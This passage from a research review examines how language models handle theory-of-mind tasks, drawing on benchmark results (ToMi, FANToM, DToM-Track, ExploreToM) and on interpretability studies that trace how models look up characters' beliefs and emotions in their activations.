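| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude without reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Without reasoning, Claude at first answered that Jake's box contained shoes, because the label would "override his memory". When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. De Haan and colleagues take cases like this as evidence that the model already had the necessary ability and that reasoning makes it use that ability more reliably, which they call an increase in robustness rather than a new form of theory of mind. But the comparison covers only 14 questions and only one model in both modes, and Claude with its reasoning switched off is not the same as a model that never had reasoning training.

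Almost every model failed the stories with the object in plain view. In one, Adu puts a flower *on* a chest and leaves, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. Claude listed these events correctly, but it called the story a "classic false belief task" and gave the usual answer, that Adu would look on the chest, even though Adu could see the flower on the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a model needs to picture the scene to notice this.

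But the models' answer is easier to defend here than in Ullman's version, where John looked around the room. De Haan and colleagues never mention Adu looking, and they end the story by saying that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. The same is true of their story with transparent containers, so these scores of zero are weak evidence of a failure in theory of mind.

### More reasoning, different mistakes

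De Haan and colleagues also reproduce benchmark results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025. Some are for OpenAI models run at different levels of reasoning effort, so readers can see how more reasoning affects the same model. A reworded version of ToMi has separate scores for characters who are mistaken and those who are not. The MMToM-QA scores are for a text-only version. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

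| | ToMi: false belief | ToMi: true belief | ToMi: average | MMToM-QA: beliefs | MMToM-QA: goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 | 74.5 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 37.8 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 | 94.2 | 42.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 97.1 | 44.9 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 | 96.1 | 57.1 |
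| o1, medium effort | 96.0 | 45.5 | 70.8 | 94.1 | 60.2 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 | 95.1 | 59.2 |

On ToMi, more reasoning effort made o3-mini almost perfect on false beliefs and very poor on true ones, so its average stayed the same. It apparently became more likely to treat characters as mistaken without getting better at telling which ones were. A benchmark that contained only false beliefs would have shown a gain of 37 points. The o3-mini result counts against the claim that reasoning makes models more robust, but with more effort o1's score on true beliefs rose by 12 points and its score on false beliefs hardly changed.

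Results on MMToM-QA better support the idea that reasoning about beliefs takes several steps. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by 25.5 points on beliefs but only 7.1 on goals. The model could have reached its belief score of 97.1% by habitually treating people as mistaken only if that were the right answer to almost every question. Additional effort didn't improve o1's belief score, but it was already 96.1% at the lowest setting.

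Economic games can test such reasoning without a familiar story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's expectations. Asking GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about level with people. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance, so the extra step can improve a model's play without giving it accurate beliefs about the opponent. GPT-5, which reasons without being asked, did about as well as people in this game and better than they did at rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

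### How many steps does a false-belief question take?

A reader can answer Ullman's cat story by keeping a record of where the cat is and where John believes it is. With glass containers, the record differs from the original only in the last row:

| Event | Where the cat is | John's belief if the containers are opaque | John's belief if they are glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| John puts the cat in the first container | First | First | First |
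| John leaves | First | First | First |
| Mark moves the cat | Second | First | First |
| John returns and looks around | Second | First | Second |

Keeping the record takes four steps, but in the original story a reader can skip them all by using a simple rule: John thinks the cat is where he left it. The number of steps therefore depends on how the reader solves the problem as well as on the question. The rule fails when the containers are glass. Both stories leave John's belief unstated and need an equally long record, so the fact that the belief is unstated can't explain why one story is harder than the other.

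In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a program keep such a record for longer stories. They found that seven actions were enough to describe the events in three benchmarks: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. A language model first translates the story into these actions. The program then checks that each action is possible and updates its record of where everything is and who has seen or heard what. The model uses this record to answer the question. Yi and colleagues place Sally-Anne stories near the simplest end of their scale, because a sentence such as "Mary moves the ball to the basket" names the person, the object and the destination.

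These are GPT-4o's scores in per cent on two of the benchmarks:

| | Chain-of-thought only | List of actions | List of actions and checked record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 61.4 | 77.4 | 88.3 |
| MuMA-ToM | 41.8 | 79.6 | 88.8 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly test whether a model can read events correctly and keep track of them, and that reasoning about beliefs is a smaller problem. Of 40 remaining mistakes they examined, 13 came from an incorrect or incomplete record of events and 27 from faulty reasoning about a correct one. However, their conclusion depends on what counts as reasoning about beliefs, because the record includes who has seen and heard what, and working that out is most of the task in a false-belief story.

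The record also helped more with goals than with beliefs. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o gained 42 points on goals and only 6 on beliefs, but it had less room to improve on beliefs because it already scored 85.3% with chain-of-thought prompting alone. On MuMA-ToM, it started at 57.8% on beliefs and gained 31 points there, compared with 61 and 46 points on the two kinds of goal question. Losing track of events therefore causes some wrong answers about beliefs, but it lowers scores on goals at least as much.

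## FANToM and DToM-Track: who knows what as a conversation goes on

People join and leave conversations, so each of them hears a different part. FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether language models can keep track of what each person heard. DToM-Track, from March 2026, tests whether models can still tell what someone believed before new information changed their mind. Models are usually good at telling who heard which remark. They make more mistakes when they have to ignore something the character never heard, or a newer belief that has replaced the one in the question.

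### Gina misses part of the conversation

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses 256 conversations that an OpenAI model wrote. In each, up to five people at a time chat about a topic such as pets or retirement. Someone leaves to get a coffee or take a phone call, and the others keep talking.

In one conversation, Sabrina asks Anna how she stayed motivated when her CrossFit training was hard. Anna replies that she kept reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. When Gina comes back, Sabrina tells her only that they were discussing their most challenging workouts. The conversation then turns to music, and Anna mentions that upbeat songs get her going.

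| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| How does Gina believe Anna motivated herself in difficult workouts? | By listening to upbeat songs |
| Who knows the correct answer to the question of how Anna motivated herself? | Sabrina and Anna |
| Who knows that Anna reminded herself why she wanted to get fit? | Sabrina and Anna |

Each of these comes in two formats, making six question types. Models answer the belief question once in their own words and once by choosing between two options. For the other two, they list the people who know and also answer yes or no for each person.

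The wrong option for Gina's belief is that Anna reminded herself of her reasons. Anna did do this, and the option repeats words from the conversation, so a model that doesn't track who was present will choose it. The right option fits somewhat loosely, because enjoying music at the gym is not quite the same as using it to get through a hard workout. In many other items, the right answer is that the person doesn't know.

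All six types of question depend on the fact that Gina was away when Anna explained. Nobody in the conversation mentions what Gina believes, but she announces her return, which makes it clear that she was away.

### The original results

The table gives percentage scores for the best model in 2023, the June version of GPT-4. The yes-or-no rows give F1 scores, and the other rows give accuracy. The human scores come from student volunteers, who answered 32 sets of questions that left out the yes-or-no versions.

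| | GPT-4, direct answer | GPT-4, chain-of-thought | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person believes, two options | 73.3 | 80.6 | 93.8 |
| Who can answer the question, list | 37.8 | 51.1 | 90.6 |
| Who knows the fact, list | 36.4 | 63.6 | 90.6 |
| Who can answer the question, yes or no | 85.9 | 88.5 | – |
| Who knows the fact, yes or no | 90.3 | 92.1 | – |
| Everything above right for the same fact | 12.3 | 26.6 | 87.5 |

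GPT-4 chose the right belief almost three times out of four, but it got the belief question and all the related questions right only one time in eight. Most of the other models scored below 1% on this combined measure. Kim and colleagues call such success "illusory", because a model that had worked out who heard what should be able to answer all the questions.

Part of the fall comes from requiring several correct answers at once. If GPT-4's mistakes on the belief question and the two lists were unrelated, it would get all three right about 0.733 × 0.378 × 0.364 = 10% of the time. The same calculation gives 77% for people, but they scored 87.5%, close to the highest score their results on the single questions allow. People who knew who had heard what therefore tended to get the whole set right. GPT-4's correct answers were much less closely related, though its score of 12.3% also required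 correct yes-or-no answers.

These results give mixed evidence on whether extra steps make a question harder. A model asked who can answer a question must first find the answer, while a model asked who knows a fact is given the fact. In the yes-or-no format, all eight models that Kim and colleagues compared scored 4 to 19 points lower on who can answer than on who knows the fact. But when the seven models in another comparison answered directly, all of them scored higher on second-order belief questions than on first-order ones, although second-order questions should take more steps. The June version of GPT-4, for example, scored 66.7% on second-order beliefs and 63.8% on first-order ones.

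Written reasoning made models less likely to list people who had missed the information, but most models left out more of the people who had heard it. On ToMi, extra reasoning shifted o3-mini's mistakes in the same direction.

### FANToM in 2026

Frontier models now do far better. In a re-test posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, Lukas Frei used 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 got every question right in 67.4% of the sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The human baseline is still the 87.5% from 2023.

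The gap between models and people is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In the human baseline, people got 28 of 32 sets right, and they had fewer questions to answer per set. The comparison with GPT-4's 12.3% is also approximate, because a language model graded the new answers, while Kim and colleagues used fixed rules.

Frei found that the newer models still did better when choosing between two beliefs than when listing who knew something. They credited people with too much knowledge in some cases and too little in others. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a village in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel arrives afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story. In another case, GPT-5.5 wrongly left out a man called Cash because he had not explicitly confirmed what he thought, although he had been there to hear the relevant remarks.

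Some items are faulty. In one, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model sensibly answered that he thinks she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. Frei suggests that such benchmarks may also need to assess the reasoning behind an answer.

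*ABACUS* (2026) uses a stricter check on guessing. It pairs FANToM questions about the same person so that the right answer is yes for one and no for the other. A model that always treats people as informed, or always as ignorant, gets no pair right. At its maximum reasoning effort, Kimi K3 got both questions right in 50% of the pairs about who knows a fact and 52% of those about who can answer a question. It scored 70% on pairs of belief questions. It was better at choosing a person's belief than at judging what the person knew, even though the belief depends on that knowledge.

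Keeping an explicit record of the conversation helps models answer single questions. Using the checked record of events that Yi and colleagues developed, GPT-4o correctly answered 80% of FANToM's questions about who knows a piece of information and who can answer a question. They found that the record did not solve the separate problem of getting every question in a related set right.

### From what people hear to what they believe

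To find out where models go wrong, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) split the task into two steps in *Perceptions to Beliefs*. A model must first work out what each person saw or heard, then infer what that person believes. They tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on FANToM's conversations and on ToMi's short stories about moved objects.

In the perception step, the models listed who had perceived each line of the text. They named exactly the right people for 78.1% of the lines in ToMi and 92.6% in FANToM. They were almost equally accurate whether or not the text led to a false belief.

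To test the step from perception to belief, Jung and colleagues gave the models a correct list of who had perceived each line and asked the original questions. In another version, a program used the list to delete every line the character had missed. The table gives average percentage scores for the five models that took all three versions. The ToMi scores count single answers, while a FANToM set counts only if the model gets five types of question right.

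| What the model received | ToMi: true belief | ToMi: false belief | FANToM: true belief | FANToM: false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary text | 69.4 | 67.2 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| The text with a list of who perceived each line | 90.2 | 57.9 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Only the lines the character perceived | 79.3 | 98.5 | 15.2 | 23.3 |

The correct list of who had seen what didn't solve the problem on false beliefs, so losing track of this doesn't fully explain the models' failures. The average on ToMi even fell, though only because Llama-3-70B dropped from 80% to 32%. The other four models still averaged about 64%. The list did help with characters who had seen everything, so the models could use it to some extent, but not to ignore what a character had missed.

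Jung and colleagues compare this to weak inhibitory control, or difficulty suppressing irrelevant information. In the station story, a reader with this problem might know that Nadia missed the announcement and still answer "platform 9". Bloom and German made a similar point about children.

Deleting the missed lines raised ToMi scores on false beliefs to almost 100%, but it also removed the need for theory of mind, because the program had already done the difficult part of the inference. Once the story no longer mentions the second location, a model can report the only location it has read. On FANToM the effect varied widely. GPT-4o rose from 0.6% with the full list to 57.1%, while Claude 3 Sonnet reached only 5.8%, so it must have had other difficulties as well.

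The models' own judgements about who heard what were good enough for this purpose. The average on FANToM's false beliefs was 22.4% when the program deleted lines according to each model's own list, and 23.3% when it used the correct list.

More recent systems make mistakes at both steps. In an example from *Mind the Perspective* (2026), a character called Leonardo thinks a tree has sturdy branches and doesn't notice when a branch falls. The language model assumed he had seen it fall. In a FANToM example, the system correctly recorded what the person had heard but failed to match the question to the right fact in its record.

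These results support only part of DynToM's explanation. As in the stories with transparent containers, models fail at a single short step, here from "Gina didn't hear this" to "Gina doesn't know this". The difficulty seems to come less from the number of reasoning steps than from the presence of a fact that the character doesn't know and that the model may wrongly use in its answer.

### Before and after a change of mind

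In DToM-Track, the tempting fact is instead what the same person believes later. In one scenario, Alex wants a restaurant table for an anniversary dinner and assumes he can book on the day, until the manager tells him he has to book 24 hours ahead. The questions cover what Alex believed before he found out, what he believed afterwards, and when he changed his mind. The answer options include both the old belief and the new one.

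Two copies of Llama-3-70B wrote the conversations, with hidden thoughts as in ToMATO and with changes planned for particular turns. A character often signals a change with a phrase such as "Actually" or "I just realized". *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* reports these results in per cent for six models, which had four options to choose from:

| | After the change | Before the change | When it changed | False belief |
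|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.3 | 40.9 | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.5 | 27.6 | 75.0 | 45.9 |
| Mistral Large | 65.7 | 40.0 | 75.1 | 51.7 |
| Ministral-14B | 64.9 | 30.0 | 77.8 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.9 | 12.1 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0 | 15.6 | 53.6 | 34.0 |
| Average | 63.9 | 27.7 | 67.5 | 44.7 |

On average, the models were barely better than chance at identifying the earlier belief, although they could usually tell when it had changed. The two smallest Llama models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have favored particular wrong answers, most likely the new belief.

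The researchers compare this to recency bias, people's tendency to give the latest information more weight than what came before. They also suggest that the new belief interferes with retrieving the old one. The whole conversation is still in the model's input, but the model has to find the right part and ignore the rest, much as it does when a character in FANToM has missed part of the conversation.

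Some of the earlier beliefs may also be hard to find in the conversation. For example, Alex might never say that he expects to book on the day. A language model screened out questions it classified as unanswerable, but no people took the test, so nobody knows how hard the remaining questions are for a careful reader. Most of the six models tested were small even by the standards of the time, and none was a reasoning model.

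This difficulty could have lowered belief scores in DynToM, where some of the wrong options are beliefs from later scenes, but it doesn't explain why models there did worse on beliefs than on emotions. Of DToM-Track's 5,794 questions, 1,136 are about beliefs and 774 are about emotions, with the rest about intentions, desires and knowledge. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for each kind of state, so its results show that models have trouble with earlier mental states but not whether they have more trouble with beliefs.

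This problem can affect emotion questions. *AffToM* (2026) tests reasoning about feelings in groups where some people learn of an event later than others. It asks about the time before an event and the time after it. When models got only one of the two questions right, it was more often the one about the time after. Their most common mistake on questions about the time before was to use information that came out later.

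### Losing track of plain facts

Models also make mistakes about facts that all the characters agree on. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built ExploreToM, a program that writes stories from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or sending a message, and records exactly what each character knows. As it extends a story, it tests a language model on the story so far and favours the versions in which the model makes the most mistakes.

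Suppose Beth salts an apple in front of Anne, leaves the kitchen and texts Charles about it. "Does Charles know that the apple is salted?" has a different answer from the same question about someone who neither saw it happen nor heard of it. Other questions have the same answer for every character, so a model needs only to keep track of the facts. These are the models' scores in per cent:

| | Answer depends on the character | Same answer for every character |
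|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49 | 31 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 45 | 26 |

All three models scored about 20 points lower on the questions that require only the facts. The program had searched for stories that confused the models, so this does not mean that facts are generally harder than beliefs. But as Yi and colleagues also found, some wrong answers about beliefs come from losing track of events. The number of steps needed to infer the belief does not explain those errors.

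ExploreToM can also turn its bare lists of actions into ordinary prose, which raised average accuracy by 12 points. Sclar and colleagues say this is partly because the model that wrote the prose sometimes made the characters' mental states more explicit. That supports the idea that stating mental states makes questions easier, though prose may help in other ways too.

The project also suggests why models may answer so readily with the facts. When the program generated stories at random instead of searching for difficult ones, at least 78% contained no question on which the characters' beliefs differed. If most training text is similar, models can usually predict what people believe from what is true. Sclar and colleagues found that training on more stories in which beliefs differ improved a small model's scores on ToMi.

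Training on stories doesn't necessarily help with conversations. Training Llama-3.1-8B on ExploreToM stories raised its ToMi score from 68% to 95%, but its joint score on FANToM stayed close to zero. The researchers attribute this to the length of FANToM's conversations, which can be more than three times as long as anything in the training data.

### What Mark does next

All these benchmarks ask directly about beliefs or knowledge, which may remind a model to consider them. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids asking about them directly. Its 500 questions are about short stories that mention something the main character cannot know. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog Rufus in a park. Rufus stops among the trees beside a badly injured person. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The question is whether Mark will look for Rufus next or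 call 911.

Mark doesn't know about the injured person, so he will look for the dog. Two people correctly answered 92% of the questions they were given. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69%, Gemini 3 Pro 67% and GPT-5.4 61%, while GPT-4o did no better than chance. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by only one point.

Telling the models to pay attention to what the character knew raised their scores by an average of 14.8 points, and the best score was 85%. The models were therefore better able to work out what Mark knew than their first answers suggested. Reminders had a similar effect in SimpleToM.

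The low scores may partly reflect expectations about stories. A writer who mentions a bleeding stranger probably intends someone to find him soon, and a model that has read many stories could be predicting the plot instead of Mark's next move. But the people who took the test read the same stories without the reminder and were not often misled.

### Making someone believe something

If models tend to overlook what characters know, a task that centers on controlling that knowledge should bring out their ability to track it. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models such a task in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. The model plays Anne and has to give Sally a false belief, rather than answer questions about it. It can move objects and send people in and out of rooms, but it can't persuade anyone by talking.

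To make Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby, for example, a model could let her see it in the kitchen, send her out, and move it to the lobby. The model then has to keep her out of the lobby. Some goals are second-order, and some combine up to three such beliefs, all of which must hold at the end.

For each goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal comes about and asked the model about the resulting beliefs and facts. These are the results on the 440 tasks that involve false beliefs, with each task counting only if the model got everything right:

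| | Answered the questions (%) | Brought about the beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 0.0 |

The 40 human participants, who had practised on two simple tasks and moved things around on a screen, scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but lower than GPT-5, the only model to beat them. Creating false beliefs was harder than creating true ones for both people and models. This makes sense because creating a false belief requires hiding something as well as showing something.

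How well a model answered the questions was a poor guide to how well it could bring about the beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5 on the questions but less than half as well at bringing about the beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded in 74 tasks where it had answered at least one of the questions wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that models trained to act as agents may be better equipped for tasks that require action.

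GPT-5's success shows that a model can plan around who sees what in a simple world where people go wherever it sends them and every action is stated. FANToM's conversations require more interpretation, and nothing in the story about Mark prompts the model to think about what anyone knows. The GPT-5 experiment tested only beliefs, so it can't show whether the model would be better or worse at making someone feel an emotion or form an intention.

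## Inside the network: how a model looks up a character's belief

A model's answers don't show how many steps it took to work out a character's belief, so researchers have looked for those steps in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. In very short stories, models find the belief through a chain of linked lookups, with an extra one when the belief depends on what the character saw. This fits the DynToM researchers' idea that beliefs take several steps to infer. The process looks shorter for emotions, but that evidence comes from different models and from texts about one person's feelings.

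### Attention, patching and classifiers

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These numbers pass through a series of layers (80 in Llama-3-70B), each of which adds its output to them. The model predicts the next word from the numbers at the last token, so anything it needs from earlier in the story has to reach that token. Attention heads, small components within each layer, move this information. Each head compares numbers computed from one token with numbers computed from the earlier tokens and copies information from the best matches.

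Activation patching tests what the activations at a particular layer and token do. A researcher runs the model on two slightly different stories, copies those activations from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. If the answer changes as the researcher predicted, the copied activations carry information that affects the answer.

Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the model's activations, such as whether a character holds a certain belief. The probe reads the activations without changing them. If it predicts well, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

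### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used patching to trace how a model answers questions about stories like this one. Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

In Llama-3-70B, the answer takes shape like this:

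1. The model tags each character, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are second. The researchers call these tags ordering IDs.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores copies of the tags for Carla and the cup alongside the tag "second drink". This binds the three together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their tags travel to the last token.
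4. Attention at the last token matches these copies with the ones stored at "coffee" and brings back the tag "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
5. Attention then uses "second drink" to find the word itself and brings back "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

The tags work like cloakroom tickets. The last token first receives a number that shows where the drink is, and only later the drink.

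The best evidence for this comes from an answer that is wrong in both stories. The researchers paired the story with one that introduces Carla and her cup first and has different drinks, so that the right answer is "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activations at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story:

| Layers the activations came from | Model's answer | What the last token must have held |
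|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | The tag "first drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The drink itself |

Beer is the first drink in the coffee story, so the model must have received a position and looked up the drink there. The model switched to tea in all 80 pairs of stories, and it switched to beer with similar consistency.

Other patches located the earlier steps. Swapping the activations at the two drinks made the model name the other drink, most reliably in layers 33 to 38. Changing the tags on the characters and containers had little effect, because the stored copies of the tags and the copies in the question changed together and still matched. When the researchers also held the activations at the drinks fixed, the copies no longer matched, and the answer switched.

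Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B go through the same stages. The researchers also repeated some of the experiments on BigToM and found similar stages in similar layers, although the model encoded the tags differently there.

The binding and answer lookbacks are not specific to beliefs. In the restaurant story, nobody is mistaken and each character knows what they poured, so answering "Which drink did Carla pour?" would probably require the same two lookbacks. Answering "How does Carla feel?" might also require them in a story that states two people's feelings.

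### When Bob can see Carla

The step that depends most on perspective comes in when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The correct answer to what Bob believes the cup contains is then "coffee". If the story doesn't say Bob can observe her, the correct answer is "unknown", because the prompt states that people form beliefs only about what they do or see.

The model creates another tag for the sentence about who can see whom. Up to about layer 23, patching that sentence alone changes the answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, patching the question and answer tokens alone does the same. Between those layers, neither patch works by itself but the two together do, as one would expect if the model is matching one copy of the tag with the other. Prakash and colleagues call this the visibility lookback. They suspect it brings back Carla's tag, which would let a question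 about Bob lead to her coffee, but they could not confirm this.

A belief that depends on what someone saw therefore takes three linked lookups instead of two. The extra lookup seems difficult for smaller models. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the two kinds of story.

| | Nothing about who can see whom | Story specifies who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 31.0 |
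| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.2 | 91.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 88.3 | 97.0 |

The researchers traced the three models at the bottom. With three characters and three containers, all three succeeded when the story didn't specify who could see whom, but even they could no longer answer reliably when it did. Both results fit the idea that extra steps cause errors. But the extra sentences also make the stories longer, and Llama-3.1-405B did better on the stories that had them.

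### Stated and inferred beliefs

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compared stated and inferred beliefs inside the same models. A stated belief is given in the text, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue." An inferred belief has to be worked out from what a character saw. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carla sees Anna but not Ben, so Carla thinks the cup is blue.

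The models store stated and inferred beliefs in much the same place. The researchers found a small part of the activations, which they call a slot, that holds the believed colour. Copying the slot's contents from a story about a red cup into another story changes the model's answer from blue to red. In the models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), a slot found using only one kind of belief had 74% to 97% as much control over the other kind. In one instruction-tuned model, the slot found from stated beliefs had only 47% as much control over inferred ones.

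A model needs an extra step to fill the slot when it has to infer a belief instead of reading a stated one. When the researchers changed the story so that Carla saw Ben instead of Anna, the models switched colours in about 99% of cases. When the story stated the belief, adding a clause about what someone saw changed the answer in at most 5% of cases. This extra step is direct evidence for part of the DynToM hypothesis.

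But an extra step does not always produce wrong answers. Three models with about 3 billion parameters were unreliable on the painted-cup stories, while three with about 7 billion solved them whichever painter came first. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes. Stories this short may be too easy for the extra step to matter.

Steele and colleagues found a second mechanism, which matters for both stated and inferred beliefs. If Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, the model has to choose between the two colours. A part of the activations at the end of the question, separate from the slot, selects either the belief or the reality. The researchers call this part a router. Patching it switched the answer from the true colour to the believed one, or back, in every case. When the researchers removed the belief router from one model, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to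 zero.

If the question didn't specify a point of view, the models usually gave the true colour. Models also kept making mistakes on FANToM after Jung and colleagues told them who had heard what. This could also be because they failed to select the belief over the fact, but the researchers did not look inside the models.

### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

The mechanism for false beliefs may have little to do with minds. In November 2026, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared three kinds of problem:

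- Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would she go to find it?
- A photographer takes a picture of the truck before the owner moves it. Where does the picture show the truck?
- A Python program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In each case, something preserves an earlier state of the world, and that state is the right answer. The researchers paired these cases with versions in which the new state is the right answer, because Alice sees the move, the photographer comes later, or the program gives the same list a second name instead of copying it.

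In Qwen2.5-14B, one group of attention heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, responds to whether the belief, photograph or copy is out of date. A later group, in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. Largely the same heads mattered for out-of-date beliefs, photographs and code. Their effects on the belief problems correlated at 0.76 with their effects on the photograph problems and at 0.87 with their effects on the code problems. The signals were also partly interchangeable. Adding the "out of date" signal from the photograph problems to the belief stories pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more strongly than the belief signal did, and the code signal had 75% of the effect.

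Like Bloom and German's comparison of the two tasks in children, this suggests a different reason belief questions might be hard. They often require the model to keep an old state of the world separate from the new one, while questions about what someone feels or intends often don't. Sahin and colleagues expect the same heads to matter for other mental states only when a question requires that separation, but they did not test intentions or desires. They also note that their experiments don't rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs.

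### Reading and changing beliefs

Before anyone had traced these lookups, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) showed that simple classifiers can predict beliefs from a model's activations. In one BigToM story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. The researchers gave Mistral-7B the story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." For each attention head, they trained one classifier to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

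Classifiers on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. On most heads they could not predict Noor's belief, but on a small group in the middle layers they did so with over 80% accuracy. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this belief information is more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that classifiers can also detect a character's beliefs in models that process video as well as text.

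Zhu and colleagues then pushed Mistral's activations in the directions the classifiers had found while the model answered questions about characters' beliefs. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent.

| Change to the activations | True belief | False belief | Both versions of a story right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| In a random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
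| Away from "this is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it isn't true" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The third row shows why a successful classifier isn't enough. The classifier could read the character's belief, but strengthening the belief signal did not help. Weakening the signal for the truth did help, and doing both helped most. The researchers suggest that the truth signal was overpowering the belief signal, which again points to interference from the facts.

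The gains were not always real improvements. In DeepSeek-7B, the combined change raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 73% to 63%. The model got both versions right in 38% of stories, up from 37%, so it had mainly become more inclined to treat characters as mistaken.

Steele and colleagues found an even sharper difference between what can be read from a model's activations and what the model uses to answer. A classifier given the activations at the colour word perfectly distinguished the colour Anna believed from the true one. But the slot at that word, which controlled the answer, worked the same way for both.

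### Where emotions appear

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used the same tools to study how models infer emotions from 6,800 short descriptions of events. The people who experienced the events had reported which of 13 emotions they felt and rated the event on 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was or who was responsible. The model had to name the emotion in its next word.

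In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, classifiers read the emotion more and more accurately up to layer 10 and improved little after that. Copying the last token's activations from another description, a method called patching, had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 onwards it usually transferred that description's emotion. Copying only what attention had added transferred the emotion only in layers 9 to 11. Layer 9 is also the first layer where the last token attends to emotionally important words.

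A few neighbouring layers seem to collect the emotional clues, which the model then immediately turns into an answer. All ten models in the study, from four companies and a research institute, showed this pattern in their middle layers.

Tak and colleagues also found and changed appraisals inside the model. Strengthening the signal for "someone else is responsible" at layer 9 made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it produced more "guilt". Strengthening pleasantness produced more joy and pride. The same changes gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones.

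The evidence doesn't establish that the model goes from the event to an appraisal and then to an emotion, a sequence that would make emotions a multi-step inference too. The researchers acknowledge that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions. People who blame someone else tend to be angry, so the signal for blame may contain some of the signal for anger. The researchers removed its overlap with other appraisals, but not with emotions. Classifiers also detect appraisals poorly in the early layers and best near the end, which is odd if the model needs them to work out the emotion.

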